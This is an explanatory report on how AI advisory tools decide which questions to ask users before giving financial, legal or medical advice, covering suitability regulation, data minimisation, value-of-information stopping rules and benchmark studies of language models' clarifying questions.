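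If the firm doesn't obtain the required information, it "shall not recommend investment services or financial instruments to the client". This applies even if the client is reluctant to share it. Better Regulation's *Disclosure of information by the client on his/her financial situation* (2016) reproduces ESMA's answer that the firm must still collect all the necessary information when clients won't fully disclose their finances. The rule is looser for services that involve no advice, such as carrying out a client's own order. For these, Article 25(3) generally requires the firm to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, but if the client says too little, the firm need only warn them that it can't judge whether the product is appropriate.

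The firm must also take "reasonable steps" to ensure the information is reliable. Under Article 54, these include telling clients why accuracy matters, asking questions they are likely to understand, and checking for obvious inaccuracies. Article 55 lets a firm rely on what clients say unless it knows or ought to know that the information is "manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete". If a client tells a chatbot that she has retired and later enters a monthly salary, the firm would struggle to argue that it could not have known something was wrong.

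These duties apply fully to automated advice. Under Article 54, the investment firm is responsible for the assessment, and that responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". A firm that lets a language model choose the questions is still responsible for any the model leaves out. However, the articles bind investment firms, and they don't settle whether the developer of a general chatbot is providing investment advice at all.

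The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires American brokers who advise the public to exercise reasonable diligence and have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in the customer's best interest, given their investment profile. The rule has no separate ban like the one in Article 54, but a broker who knows very little about a customer would find it hard to show such a basis. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) list risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and liquidity needs (how soon the client may want the money back) among the facts a suitable recommendation must reflect, though the models they audited relied mainly on risk tolerance.

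The EU nearly shortened its list of facts that advisers must gather. Under a provisional deal from December 2025, advisers would no longer have had to assess clients' knowledge and experience when recommending diversified, non-complex and cost-efficient products, according to A&O Shearman's *Council of EU and EP reach provisional agreement*. They would have assessed suitability using "proportionate and necessary information", according to FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers*. In November 2026, however, the European Parliament unexpectedly voted against new rules to protect small investors. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that members objected to too much bureaucracy and too little protection. The vote was narrow, according to Schebitz's *Kleinanleger-Schutz* (2026). The existing duty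 to ask about knowledge and experience therefore appears to remain in place.

### What data-protection law keeps off the list

Data-protection law, however, limits the personal data a tool may collect. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which they are collected, a principle called data minimisation. UK law has the same principle. Steenhuis and Harvey apply it to intake questions as a design standard, even though their tool serves Oregon, and pair it with the American Bar Association's advice to avoid "excessive detail".

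Suitability rules and data minimisation conflict less than they seem to, because both depend on what information is necessary for a purpose. If no answer to a question could change the advice, suitability rules give a firm no reason to ask it, and minimisation counts against asking. The minimisation principle also requires data to be "adequate", which counts against collecting too little. A designer who has written down how each fact affects the advice can justify every question under both sets of rules.

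A screening question can be necessary even if nearly everyone answers no. Most people seeking a divorce lawyer would have no abuse to report, but the tool can't identify those who do without asking, and the answer changes which lawyer it should recommend. If a yes is enough to choose the lawyer, the tool has no such reason to ask for details of the abuse.

Minimisation also affects how precise a question should be. The tips tool can ask whether income is above $150,000 and request the exact figure only from people who say yes. An investment adviser usually needs to know the client's actual income and savings, because how large a loss the client could bear depends on them.

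Free text is harder to limit because people describing a problem may include names, addresses and medical history that the tool never requested. The Missouri tool asked tenants to leave out anything that identified them, and it kept the personal information that it collected elsewhere separate from the language model.

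## Working out whether another question is worth asking

A designer who has listed the decisive facts still has to choose how many the tool should ask about. Someone with a sore back won't answer thirty questions before hearing about a painkiller, and most of the answers wouldn't change the advice for that person. The tool needs a *stopping rule*, which determines when it stops asking questions. One such rule compares the *value of information*, or how much an answer would improve the expected outcome, with the trouble of asking.

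Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the idea of value of information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) to help decide whether an experiment is worth running, and Howard developed it in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Developers of medical software adopted the idea early. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) describes diagnostic programs that recommended a test only if the value of its result exceeded its cost.

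### The calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language models. Their calculation has five steps.

1. **Beliefs.** The tool lists the situations the user might be in and gives each a probability. Call a situation θ and its probability *b*(θ).
2. **The value of acting now.** Each piece of advice *a* has a utility *U*(θ, *a*) in each situation, a number for how good the result would be. The tool averages these utilities, weighted by the probabilities, and takes the advice with the highest average: *V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).
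3. **The value after each reply.** Each possible reply *y* to a question *q* would change the beliefs from *b* to *b′*, and perhaps change the best advice too. The tool repeats step 2 for every reply and weights the results by how likely each reply is: *V*after(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b′*).
4. **The difference.** VoI(*q*) = *V*after(*q*) − *V*(*b*).
5. **The cost of asking.** The tool subtracts *c*, which stands for the user's time and effort.

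Under the resulting stopping rule, the tool asks the question with the highest VoI(*q*) − *c* as long as that value is above zero. Otherwise, it stops asking and gives the best advice it can based on its current beliefs.

The difference in step 4 is zero if no reply would change the advice, as with the user's choice of pharmacy. It is never negative, because a tool that learns nothing useful can still give the advice it would have given anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), assuming that the tool predicts and interprets the replies correctly.

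The same calculation also covers referral and looking up a fact. Referral counts as another piece of advice, with its own utility in each situation, and looking up a fact counts as a question that takes less effort from the user.

### The ibuprofen question in numbers

In the earlier example of the person who asks about ibuprofen for a sore back, suppose the only open question is whether they take a blood thinner. There is a 10% chance that they do (all the numbers here are invented). Ibuprofen is worth +10 if they don't take one and −200 if they do. Paracetamol is worth +6 either way, because it is safe in both cases but, in this example, slightly less effective.

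| What the tool does | No blood thinner (90%) | Blood thinner (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends ibuprofen now | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Recommends paracetamol now | +6 | +6 | 6 |
| Asks, then recommends | +10 (ibuprofen) | +6 (paracetamol) | 9.6 |

If the tool doesn't ask, it should recommend paracetamol, which is worth 6. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The question adds 3.6, so the tool should ask it if the user's time and effort come to 0.5 on the same scale. This assumes the reply is true; the question is worth less if replies are unreliable.

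Now suppose the user says no. There is still a 0.2% chance that the user has one other risk, which would make ibuprofen worth −100. Recommending ibuprofen at once is worth 0.998 × 10 − 0.002 × 100 = 9.78. Asking first would raise that to 9.992, because the tool could recommend paracetamol to a user who has the risk. The question adds about 0.2, which is less than the penalty for asking it, so the tool recommends ibuprofen without asking.

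The second risk is still a decisive fact, but its harm is too small, at a 0.2% chance, to justify asking everyone about it. If the harm were −1,000, the same chance would make the question worth about 2, and the tool should ask. For the same reason, it should ask everyone with back pain about numbness around the genitals, although very few will say yes.

### Other ways of deciding when to stop

Designers also use simpler rules.

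| Stopping rule | The tool stops when | In the ibuprofen example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | It has asked a set number of questions | Set to two, it also asks about the 0.2% risk, which isn't worth the trouble |
| Confidence threshold | It is sure enough of its answer | Set to 90%, it recommends ibuprofen without asking, at an expected −11 |
| Greatest reduction in uncertainty | It is certain enough, or has used up a budget of questions | It may ask about something trivial before blood thinners |
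| Value of information | No question is worth more than it costs | It asks about blood thinners, then stops |

A fixed number takes no account of the user's first message, which may contain every decisive fact or none of them.

The confidence threshold fails in the example because it ignores what happens in the other 10% of cases. A tool that is 90% confident the user takes no blood thinner is also 90% confident that ibuprofen is the better choice, but recommending it is still a bad decision. Heckerman and colleagues show how to derive a threshold from the stakes instead. If *C* is the loss from acting wrongly and *B* is the gain from acting rightly, the tool should act only if its confidence exceeds *C* / (*C* + *B*). Wrongly recommending ibuprofen instead of paracetamol loses 206 points and rightly recommending it gains 4, so the threshold is 206/210, or about 98%. For the second risk,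 it is 106/110, or about 96%. No single percentage works for every question, and these two apply only to a tool that can't ask. A tool that can ask needs to be even more confident before it skips the question.

A question can also be judged by how much it reduces uncertainty, which sounds closer to the purpose of intake. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, define a question's *expected information gain* as the average amount by which the reply would reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity. This can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Expected information gain has the same formula as value of information, but with uncertainty in place of utility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that it is the special case of value of information in which only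 certainty has value.

Counting bits leaves out how much each fact matters. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate either whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either reply can supply one bit, but only the one about relocating is much use to the recruiter. In the ibuprofen case, the reply about blood thinners supplies about 0.47 bits, because the tool already expects a no. Asking whether users prefer tablets or capsules supplies a full bit if they are evenly split.

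A tool can avoid some of these trivial questions by measuring uncertainty about the answer instead of about the user. In the method described in *CLAIM* (2026), several language models answer a request before and after a simulated reply to a candidate question, and the method picks the question that most reduces the variety in their answers. But it gives a change of answer that prevents a serious bleed the same weight as one that suggests a different brand.

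### Tests against the simpler rules

Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, choosing a flight, and shopping online from a request with details removed. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis 10, and each question subtracted between 0.01 and 0.20 points. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, using a confidence threshold, and letting the model decide when it was ready to answer. For the fixed number and the threshold, they tried several settings and used the best-performing setting of each for the comparison.

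The value-of-information method did at least as well as the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, with a lead of up to 1.36 points.

| Method | Average number of questions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Never asking | 0 | 6% |
| Model decides | 6.3 | 53% |
| Confidence threshold of 90% | 6.5 | 65% |
| Fixed number | 10 | 78% |
| Value of information (at a cost of 0.01) | 8.1 | 78% |

With this model, the method used about two fewer questions than always asking ten and lost no accuracy. The confidence threshold used even fewer but stopped too soon. With Gemini, value of information reached 55% after 7.6 questions, while no other method got above 37%, even with ten. Some of that lead probably comes from better questions, because the method also picked the most valuable of several candidates at each turn.

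In one diagnosis that Dong and colleagues reproduce, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, but the correct diagnosis was constipation. The confidence threshold would have ended the questioning there. The calculation put the value of another question at 0.70 and the penalty for asking it at 0.05, so the model continued and reached the correct diagnosis after the thirteenth question. In the animal game, where a mistake mattered much less, the calculation ended the questioning after eight questions, when the model was 55% confident in its correct guess of "alpaca". The threshold would have continued until the seventeenth.

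The count of 18 is slightly too high. With GPT-4.1 and the smallest penalty per question, a fixed limit of twenty questions scored 14.40 on the combined animal and diagnosis tasks, compared with 14.14 for value of information, so the count seems to include narrow losses as draws. The paper also reports two scores, 8.64 and 7.38, for what looks like the same Gemini test, so the exact margins are uncertain.

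The method's clear losses all came with Gemini, when the penalty per question was highest. At 0.10 points per question, the method scored 1.38, while a confidence threshold scored 2.28. At 0.20 points, the method scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. A tool with accurate probabilities should not, on average, do worse by asking than by never asking, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much the replies would help.

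Dong and colleagues did not test the uncertainty rule, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did, using ambiguous factual questions from simulated users who knew what they meant. The rules based on uncertainty led models to ask extra questions that made them more certain about the user without improving their answers. With GPT-5.4-mini, these rules produced answers of similar quality to value of information but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. With a small Llama model and the most generous limits on message length, value of information scored 0.553 out of 1 after 5.6 questions, and information gain scored 0.536 after 9.1.

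When the simulated users could also correct a wrong answer and get another, value of information asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 under the same generous limits, and relied on an average of 1.3 corrections. Relying on corrections is sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, as with a draft letter to a landlord. It would be a poor way to find out that a user takes a blood thinner, because the user may have taken the tablets the tool recommended before anyone notices the mistake.

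### Where the probabilities come from

The 10% in the ibuprofen example was invented, and a real tool's figure may not be much better, because designers seldom know how many of the people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen take a blood thinner. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate the probabilities itself and update them after each imagined reply. They checked the models' *calibration*, meaning whether answers given with, say, 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration was reasonable on questions about animals and worse on medical diagnosis, where the stakes are higher.

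Rough figures are often good enough. With the utilities above and a penalty of 0.5 for asking, the question about blood thinners is worth asking whenever the chance of a yes is between about 0.24% and 87.5%. An estimate of 3% or 30% instead of 10% would therefore lead to the same decision.

Small errors in the estimated probability matter more when a danger is rare. The second risk had a 0.2% chance, and its question becomes worth asking at about 0.47%. The tool must therefore distinguish a chance of two in a thousand from one of about five in a thousand, and there is little reason to trust a language model's guess to be that precise. This is another reason to write questions about such dangers by hand.

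Better estimates are possible. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a similar rule for robots deciding whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. A common way to estimate a probability is to ask a model the same question ten times and count the answers. But the ten answers are often identical, which makes the model look completely certain. In two of six set-ups, a rule that relied on the count alone never had the robot carry out a clear instruction.

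Derner combined the count with the model's graded scores for ambiguity and risk, and fitted the combination to labelled household instructions. On new household instructions, the resulting rule had an average loss of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods, one of which told the model the penalty for each kind of mistake. In two other robot settings, the rule did significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons, but never significantly worse. An advisory tool would probably need similar checks in each field it covers, since a model may estimate its certainty well on tenancy questions but not on tax.

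### Looking one question ahead

The calculation assumes that the tool will give its advice straight after the next reply. Heckerman and colleagues point out that this assumption can end the questioning too soon, because two facts may be worth learning together even if neither is worth learning alone.

A tool that looks only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful only together. In the ibuprofen example, suppose the user has a 10% chance of taking a blood thinner and an independent 10% chance of having had a stomach ulcer, and either one (or both) makes ibuprofen worth −200. If the tool asks only about the blood thinner and the answer is no, the possible ulcer still leaves ibuprofen with an expected value of −11, so the tool recommends paracetamol, as it would have done without asking. The same is true if it asks only about the ulcer, so neither question is worth anything by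 itself. If the tool asks both, there is an 81% chance that it can safely recommend ibuprofen, which is then worth 4 more than paracetamol. The pair is therefore worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, and the penalty for asking them is at most 1. A tool that looks only one question ahead would still recommend paracetamol without asking either.

Advice with a list of exceptions often has this structure. Checking every possible sequence of questions would solve the problem, but the number of sequences grows too fast to check them all. Heckerman and colleagues suggest a compromise for when no single question is worth asking on its own. The tool ranks the questions by net value and works out what the first two would be worth together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth asking, the tool asks the first question and calculates again.

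It is less clear how much the shortcut of looking only one step ahead matters in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for congenital heart disease. Both recent tests used one-step versions and still did well, though Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list looking only one step ahead as a limitation. Information gain has the same weakness if the tool applies it one question at a time. Kriz and colleagues note that a question may reveal little itself but make a much more informative one possible.

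### Questions with a fixed set of replies

Step 3 adds up the value of every possible reply, so it works only if the possible replies can be listed in advance. Dong and colleagues therefore allowed only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. This rules out open-ended requests such as "tell me about your back", which might bring up numbness, a fall or a history of cancer in a single reply.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues get around this by having a model generate five things the user might mean and a likely reply for each. The tool can then estimate the value of an open question, but only from the replies the model generated. Much of an open question's value comes from replies nobody expected. In De Lima and Yang's example, a job candidate turns out to have worked at NASA, which leads to questions the recruiter had no reason to plan.

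De Lima and Yang also object that value of information needs a specified decision, which an interview may not have. When they had 11 language models judge which statements were worth pursuing for a range of debate topics, the models often disagreed, with most correlations between pairs of models between 0.2 and 0.6. Advisory tools usually have a clearer decision, such as which painkiller or lawyer to recommend. The objection still applies when the request hides the real problem. A calculation that covers only ibuprofen and paracetamol gives the numbness question no value, because neither reply changes which painkiller is better. For the question to have value, the designer has to include "go to hospital" among the possible advice.

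### The price of the user's time

The penalty of 0.5 for asking a question was invented too, and it matters as much as the probabilities. If the penalty were 4, the tool in the example would recommend paracetamol to everyone without asking about blood thinners. The conversation would be shorter, but nine users in ten would get a slightly worse painkiller.

People make a rough version of this trade-off themselves. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave about 120 participants instructions that were sometimes unclear and had them rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to ask for clarification. Any doubt about the instruction raised the rating by about 20 points, and the rating was another 4 or 5 points higher when a mistake would do more damage, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet. Tsvilodub and colleagues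 add that there is "no obvious common currency" for wasted time and irreversible damage, but a tool that uses the formula has to measure both on the same scale.

Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a simplification. A tenth question is probably more tiresome than the first, and one about income or abuse is harder for some people to answer than one about tablets. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the penalty indirectly, by saying how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within that limit carry no penalty, and the penalty rises with every word beyond it. This gives users some control, but they have to choose a limit before they know what the questions are for.

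*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that applying the same penalty to every question can also favour typical users. If most people want the same thing, a tool that maximises the average benefit may guess without asking, and the minority gets the wrong result. The researchers then tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using a program that could ask about some kinds and had to guess the rest. Asking four questions gave the best average result, but the best number rose to nine and then to all ten as they gave more weight to the people the program served worst.

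A question that matters to only a few users can still be worth asking if skipping it could seriously harm them. This is why the example tool asks about blood thinners, although only one user in ten takes them. A tool is less likely to ask when the harm is modest, as for a taxpayer with an unusual deduction worth a few hundred dollars. Park and colleagues also assume that questions are equally burdensome for everyone, but someone in pain or reading in a second language may find each one harder to answer.

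Somebody also has to choose the utilities. Derner leaves this to the robot's operator and calls the numbers "a preference rather than an estimate". For an advisory tool, the operator is usually the company that runs it. A company that gives more weight to saving its users' time gets shorter conversations, but its users bear most of the risk of a premature answer. The EU and UK partly remove that choice for investment advice by banning recommendations made without the necessary information.

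## When language models ask and when they stop

The stopping rules in the previous section require a designer to list the possible advice and decide how much weight to give the user's time. A general chatbot asked about a sore back or a tenancy deposit usually has no such rules. At each turn, the language model's training and instructions determine whether it answers or asks a question. Researchers have studied this behaviour mainly with trivia, puzzles and written medical cases, where they can work out in advance which facts matter.

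### Noticing that a question is unclear

A model can judge a question to be ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. The researchers asked each model to answer each question and, in a separate prompt, to judge whether it was ambiguous.

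When judging the questions, nine of the ten models labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones correctly, and the tenth, GPT-4, labelled 15% correctly. But when the models had to answer the same questions, none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time, and seven asked less than 1% of the time.

Adding Wikipedia passages to the question lowered the rate further in eight of the ten models. The rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 2.3% to 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The passages made the answers more accurate, but they also seem to have signaled that the question was answerable. A tool that retrieves a user's medical or bank records might have the same problem, though Su and Cardie tested only encyclopedia text.

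"Recognise" is a generous word for what some of these models did as judges, because they also labelled many clear questions ambiguous.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
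| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished clear questions from ambiguous ones. It and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which were among the models that asked for clarification most often, asked slightly more often when the question was clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the table that asked at a noticeable rate and mostly when the question was ambiguous.

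All ten models are old; the newest, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. The questions were also ambiguous, whereas a typical request for advice is underspecified. The instruction to answer may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. Newer models do ask more in at least one setting closer to advice. In the triage test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, more than a third of free-text answers included a question for the patient.

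### Picking the one missing fact

A model that asks must also ask the right question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack a single fact. The model is given a list of questions and has to choose the one that would supply that fact. In the simplest kind of problem, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. The right question is how many she had to begin with.

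The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time on school arithmetic like this, but none scored above 50% on logic puzzles or on planning problems about stacking blocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, scored 91% on the arithmetic, 50% on the logic and 42% on the planning.

A model that can solve a problem when given all the facts often fails to choose the right question when one is missing. Li and colleagues looked only at problems that a model could solve once they had restored the missing fact. On the logic puzzles, this restriction made almost no difference, and GPT-4o chose the right question 27.4% of the time with or without it. In planning, the restriction raised GPT-4o's score from 24.5% to 33.4%.

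In another test, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" if a problem was incomplete. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o said "not sure" in only 0.7% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%.

Later models choose better. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reused the logic puzzles and told models that exactly one fact was missing. Gemini 3 Flash identified the missing fact in 78% of cases and GPT-5 in 58.5%. These scores aren't directly comparable with o1-preview's 50% on the earlier test, which had a different format.

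### Measuring whether a model gathered enough

Most requests for advice lack more than one fact, so Huang and colleagues extended the method to problems that lack up to four. Their test set has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation and medicine, as well as the Twenty Questions game. The model asks one question per turn, gets a reply, and decides whether to ask again or answer.

For the first three subjects, the researchers score each conversation twice. *Final accuracy* records whether the answer was right. *Final sufficiency* records whether the facts the model had collected by the end left only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gave. A model that guesses correctly without enough facts scores on accuracy but not on sufficiency, and its answer is premature in the sense used here.

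The logic puzzles show why accuracy and information gathering need separate scores. Each puzzle gives rules about an imaginary person called Alice, such as that anyone jittery and strange is also stubborn. The model asks about her traits and then states whether she has a particular one. When three facts were missing, Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly 67.5% of the time but had gathered enough information in only 40.5% of conversations. A model that was always right when it had enough facts, and flipped a coin when it didn't, would have scored about 70%. Most of the accuracy above 40.5% is therefore no better than guessing would produce.

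Before any questioning, Huang and colleagues also had models state how many facts a logic puzzle lacked. The models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of problems on average, but they undercounted. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50% of those with two and 25.5% of those with three. With two missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

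The models were worse at identifying which facts were missing than at counting them. No model picked the exact set for more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or more than 20% with three, and telling the models how many to look for helped only modestly. When the researchers supplied the facts, the models they tested usually solved the puzzles, several of them almost without error, which suggests that the weak step was working out what to ask.

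### Stopping too early and too late

The researchers know at which turn a model had enough facts to answer, so they can also tell when it kept asking questions after that. The figures below cover logic puzzles with three missing facts.

| Model | Stopped too early | Stopped as soon as it had enough | Kept asking after it had enough | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 14.0% | 81.5% | 97.3% |
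| gpt-oss-120B (high reasoning effort) | 9.7% | 8.8% | 81.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.2% | 6.8% | 79.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 13.5% | 27.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% | 61.8% |

No model in this test stopped at the right moment in more than one conversation in seven. The most accurate models achieved their accuracy by asking more questions than they needed, which worked well because the test didn't penalize extra questions. GPT-5 took 4.7 turns on average to solve puzzles that three well-chosen questions would always solve. A user with a sore back could probably tolerate two extra questions, but excess questions would be more of a burden if the answer depended on more facts or the questions were more intrusive.

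A model's tendency to ask too much or too little also changes with the subject, so a developer can't assume that good questioning habits in one field will carry over to another. The gene problems describe how genes switch one another on and off, and the model has to predict the state the network settles into. With four values missing, GPT-5 gathered enough information in 62.8% of these problems and rarely asked too much. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stopped too early in most of the logic puzzles, gathered enough in 90.6%. On medical cases from clinical guidelines, with four facts missing and ten irrelevant topics on the menu, Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the seven models tested, at 77.5%, compared with 65.6% for GPT-5.

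In the logic and gene problems, the models were told that the initial facts were insufficient and that they had to ask before answering, so these results don't quite show what models do without that reminder. Removing it lowered final sufficiency by 14 percentage points for the smallest model tested on the logic puzzles and by 5 to 14 points for three smaller models on the gene problems, but made no measurable difference for GPT-5-mini. Ordinary users give no such reminder, so the weaker models would probably stop asking even sooner in practice.

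In logic puzzles with two or three missing facts, a poor opening question did surprisingly little damage. Huang and colleagues compared conversations where the first question was useful to those where only the second question was useful. The share that ended with enough information differed by less than 10 percentage points for every model, and by no more than 5 for 12 of the 14. Models that continued for more turns did better, and this link grew stronger as more facts were missing. This suggests that stopping intake after one reply is a more serious fault than opening with the wrong question.

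### Asking in the wrong order

The order of the questions also matters in the guideline cases. For instance, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic changes which examination comes next. Huang and colleagues therefore checked whether the model's questions followed the guideline's order.

With three missing facts, GPT-5-mini asked for all three in only 121 of 362 conversations.

| GPT-5-mini's questions | In the guideline's order | Out of order |
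|---|---|---|
| Covered all three facts | 82.0% right (61 conversations) | 61.7% right (60) |
| Missed at least one fact | 52.9% right (210) | 25.8% right (31) |

Conversations that yield the same three facts should lead to the same advice, so the 20-point difference in the top row needs an explanation. The order itself may have misled GPT-5-mini, or the model may have asked out of order in the cases it understood least and would have got more of those wrong anyway. The researchers' statistical analysis accounts for how many facts were missing and how relevant the questions were, but not for how hard each case was in other respects.

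### Answering, asking or referring

Huang and colleagues' test doesn't allow referral. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let three newer models diagnose, ask for more evidence, or refer the patient. They took 50 synthetic patients from a diagnostic dataset and showed each case with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence revealed, which made 200 states. The models did not know how much evidence remained hidden. If a model chose to ask, it picked one hidden item from a list, saw the patient's answer, and then had to diagnose or refer.

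| First move | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 18.5% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Ask | 65.0% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Refer to a clinician | 16.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ask, when all the evidence was already visible | 50% | 6% | 2% |

At least two models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 states. Even with all the evidence visible, they disagreed in 37 of 50. Patients with the same symptoms might get a diagnosis from one product, a question from another and a referral from a third. Yang and Wu had no record of the right move in each state, so the figures show that the models disagreed but not which ones were wrong. They also ran GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning switched off and left the others on default settings, which may account for some of the differences.

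In half the cases, Qwen still requested more evidence after receiving everything the dataset offered. These requests were not necessarily excessive, because Qwen had no way to detect that the record was complete, and there is nearly always something else to ask a real patient.

The researchers then tested whether Qwen chose useful questions. In the 105 states where it asked and an item was available, they compared the item it chose with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after seeing its chosen item, compared with 57.1% after a random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of states with the chosen item and 38.1% with the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both conditions, about two-thirds of the diagnoses it gave were correct. The chosen items seem to have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without clearly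 making it more accurate, and Yang and Wu treat even the increase in diagnoses as inconclusive. Each test allowed only one question, so the results don't show what a longer interview would have achieved.

### What unnecessary questions cost

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same 200 states with only two options, to diagnose or to abstain. Comparing the two versions gives a rough estimate of what is lost by adding the options to ask questions and make referrals.

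| Outcome | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or refer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 52.5% | 39.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| No diagnosis | 31.5% | 46.0% |

With the extra options, Qwen gave 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. It avoided 14 of its 32 earlier mistakes but made some new ones, and it failed to reach a correct diagnosis in 43 of the 105 states where it had previously been right. The benefit was mainly in the cases with all the evidence visible, where wrong diagnoses fell from 9 of 50 to 2.

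Part of this downside comes from the test's design. In 25 of the 200 states, Qwen asked for evidence that didn't exist and the conversation ended there, whereas a real tool could have indicated that nothing more was available and let it answer. Some of the referrals may also have been sensible, since seeing a doctor isn't necessarily a worse outcome for a patient than getting a correct diagnosis from a chatbot. Even so, a model that asks or refers more often isn't automatically safer.

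Unnecessary questions were also the most common error in the Missouri legal-aid test. Each takes little time to answer, but a long series of them may drive users away before the tool reaches the question that matters. None of the benchmarks in this section can measure this dropout, because their simulated users and stored records provide an answer to every question, however many the tool asks.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

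Asking questions spreads the facts over several turns, which can itself make a model's answer worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once.

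Models that received all the pieces together in a list scored 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the rewording does not explain the drop in performance. The models also had repeated chances to succeed, since they could attempt an answer at any turn and a correct attempt ended the conversation in success. Their best runs were 16% worse, but consistency changed most, with the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubling.

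Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose a complete solution early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and keep building on that solution after the user had supplied facts that contradicted it. Similarly, a model that has already recommended ibuprofen might only add a caveat when the user later mentions taking blood thinners, when it should withdraw the recommendation.

Restating the facts helped, but scores stayed well below the score for complete instructions. GPT-4o scored 93.0 out of 100 with complete instructions and 59.1 when the facts arrived one at a time. The lower score rose to 76.6 when a final message repeated everything the user had said, and to 65.3 when every turn repeated the earlier facts. The final recap isn't realistic in an ordinary chat, because the tool has no way to identify the user's last message in advance.

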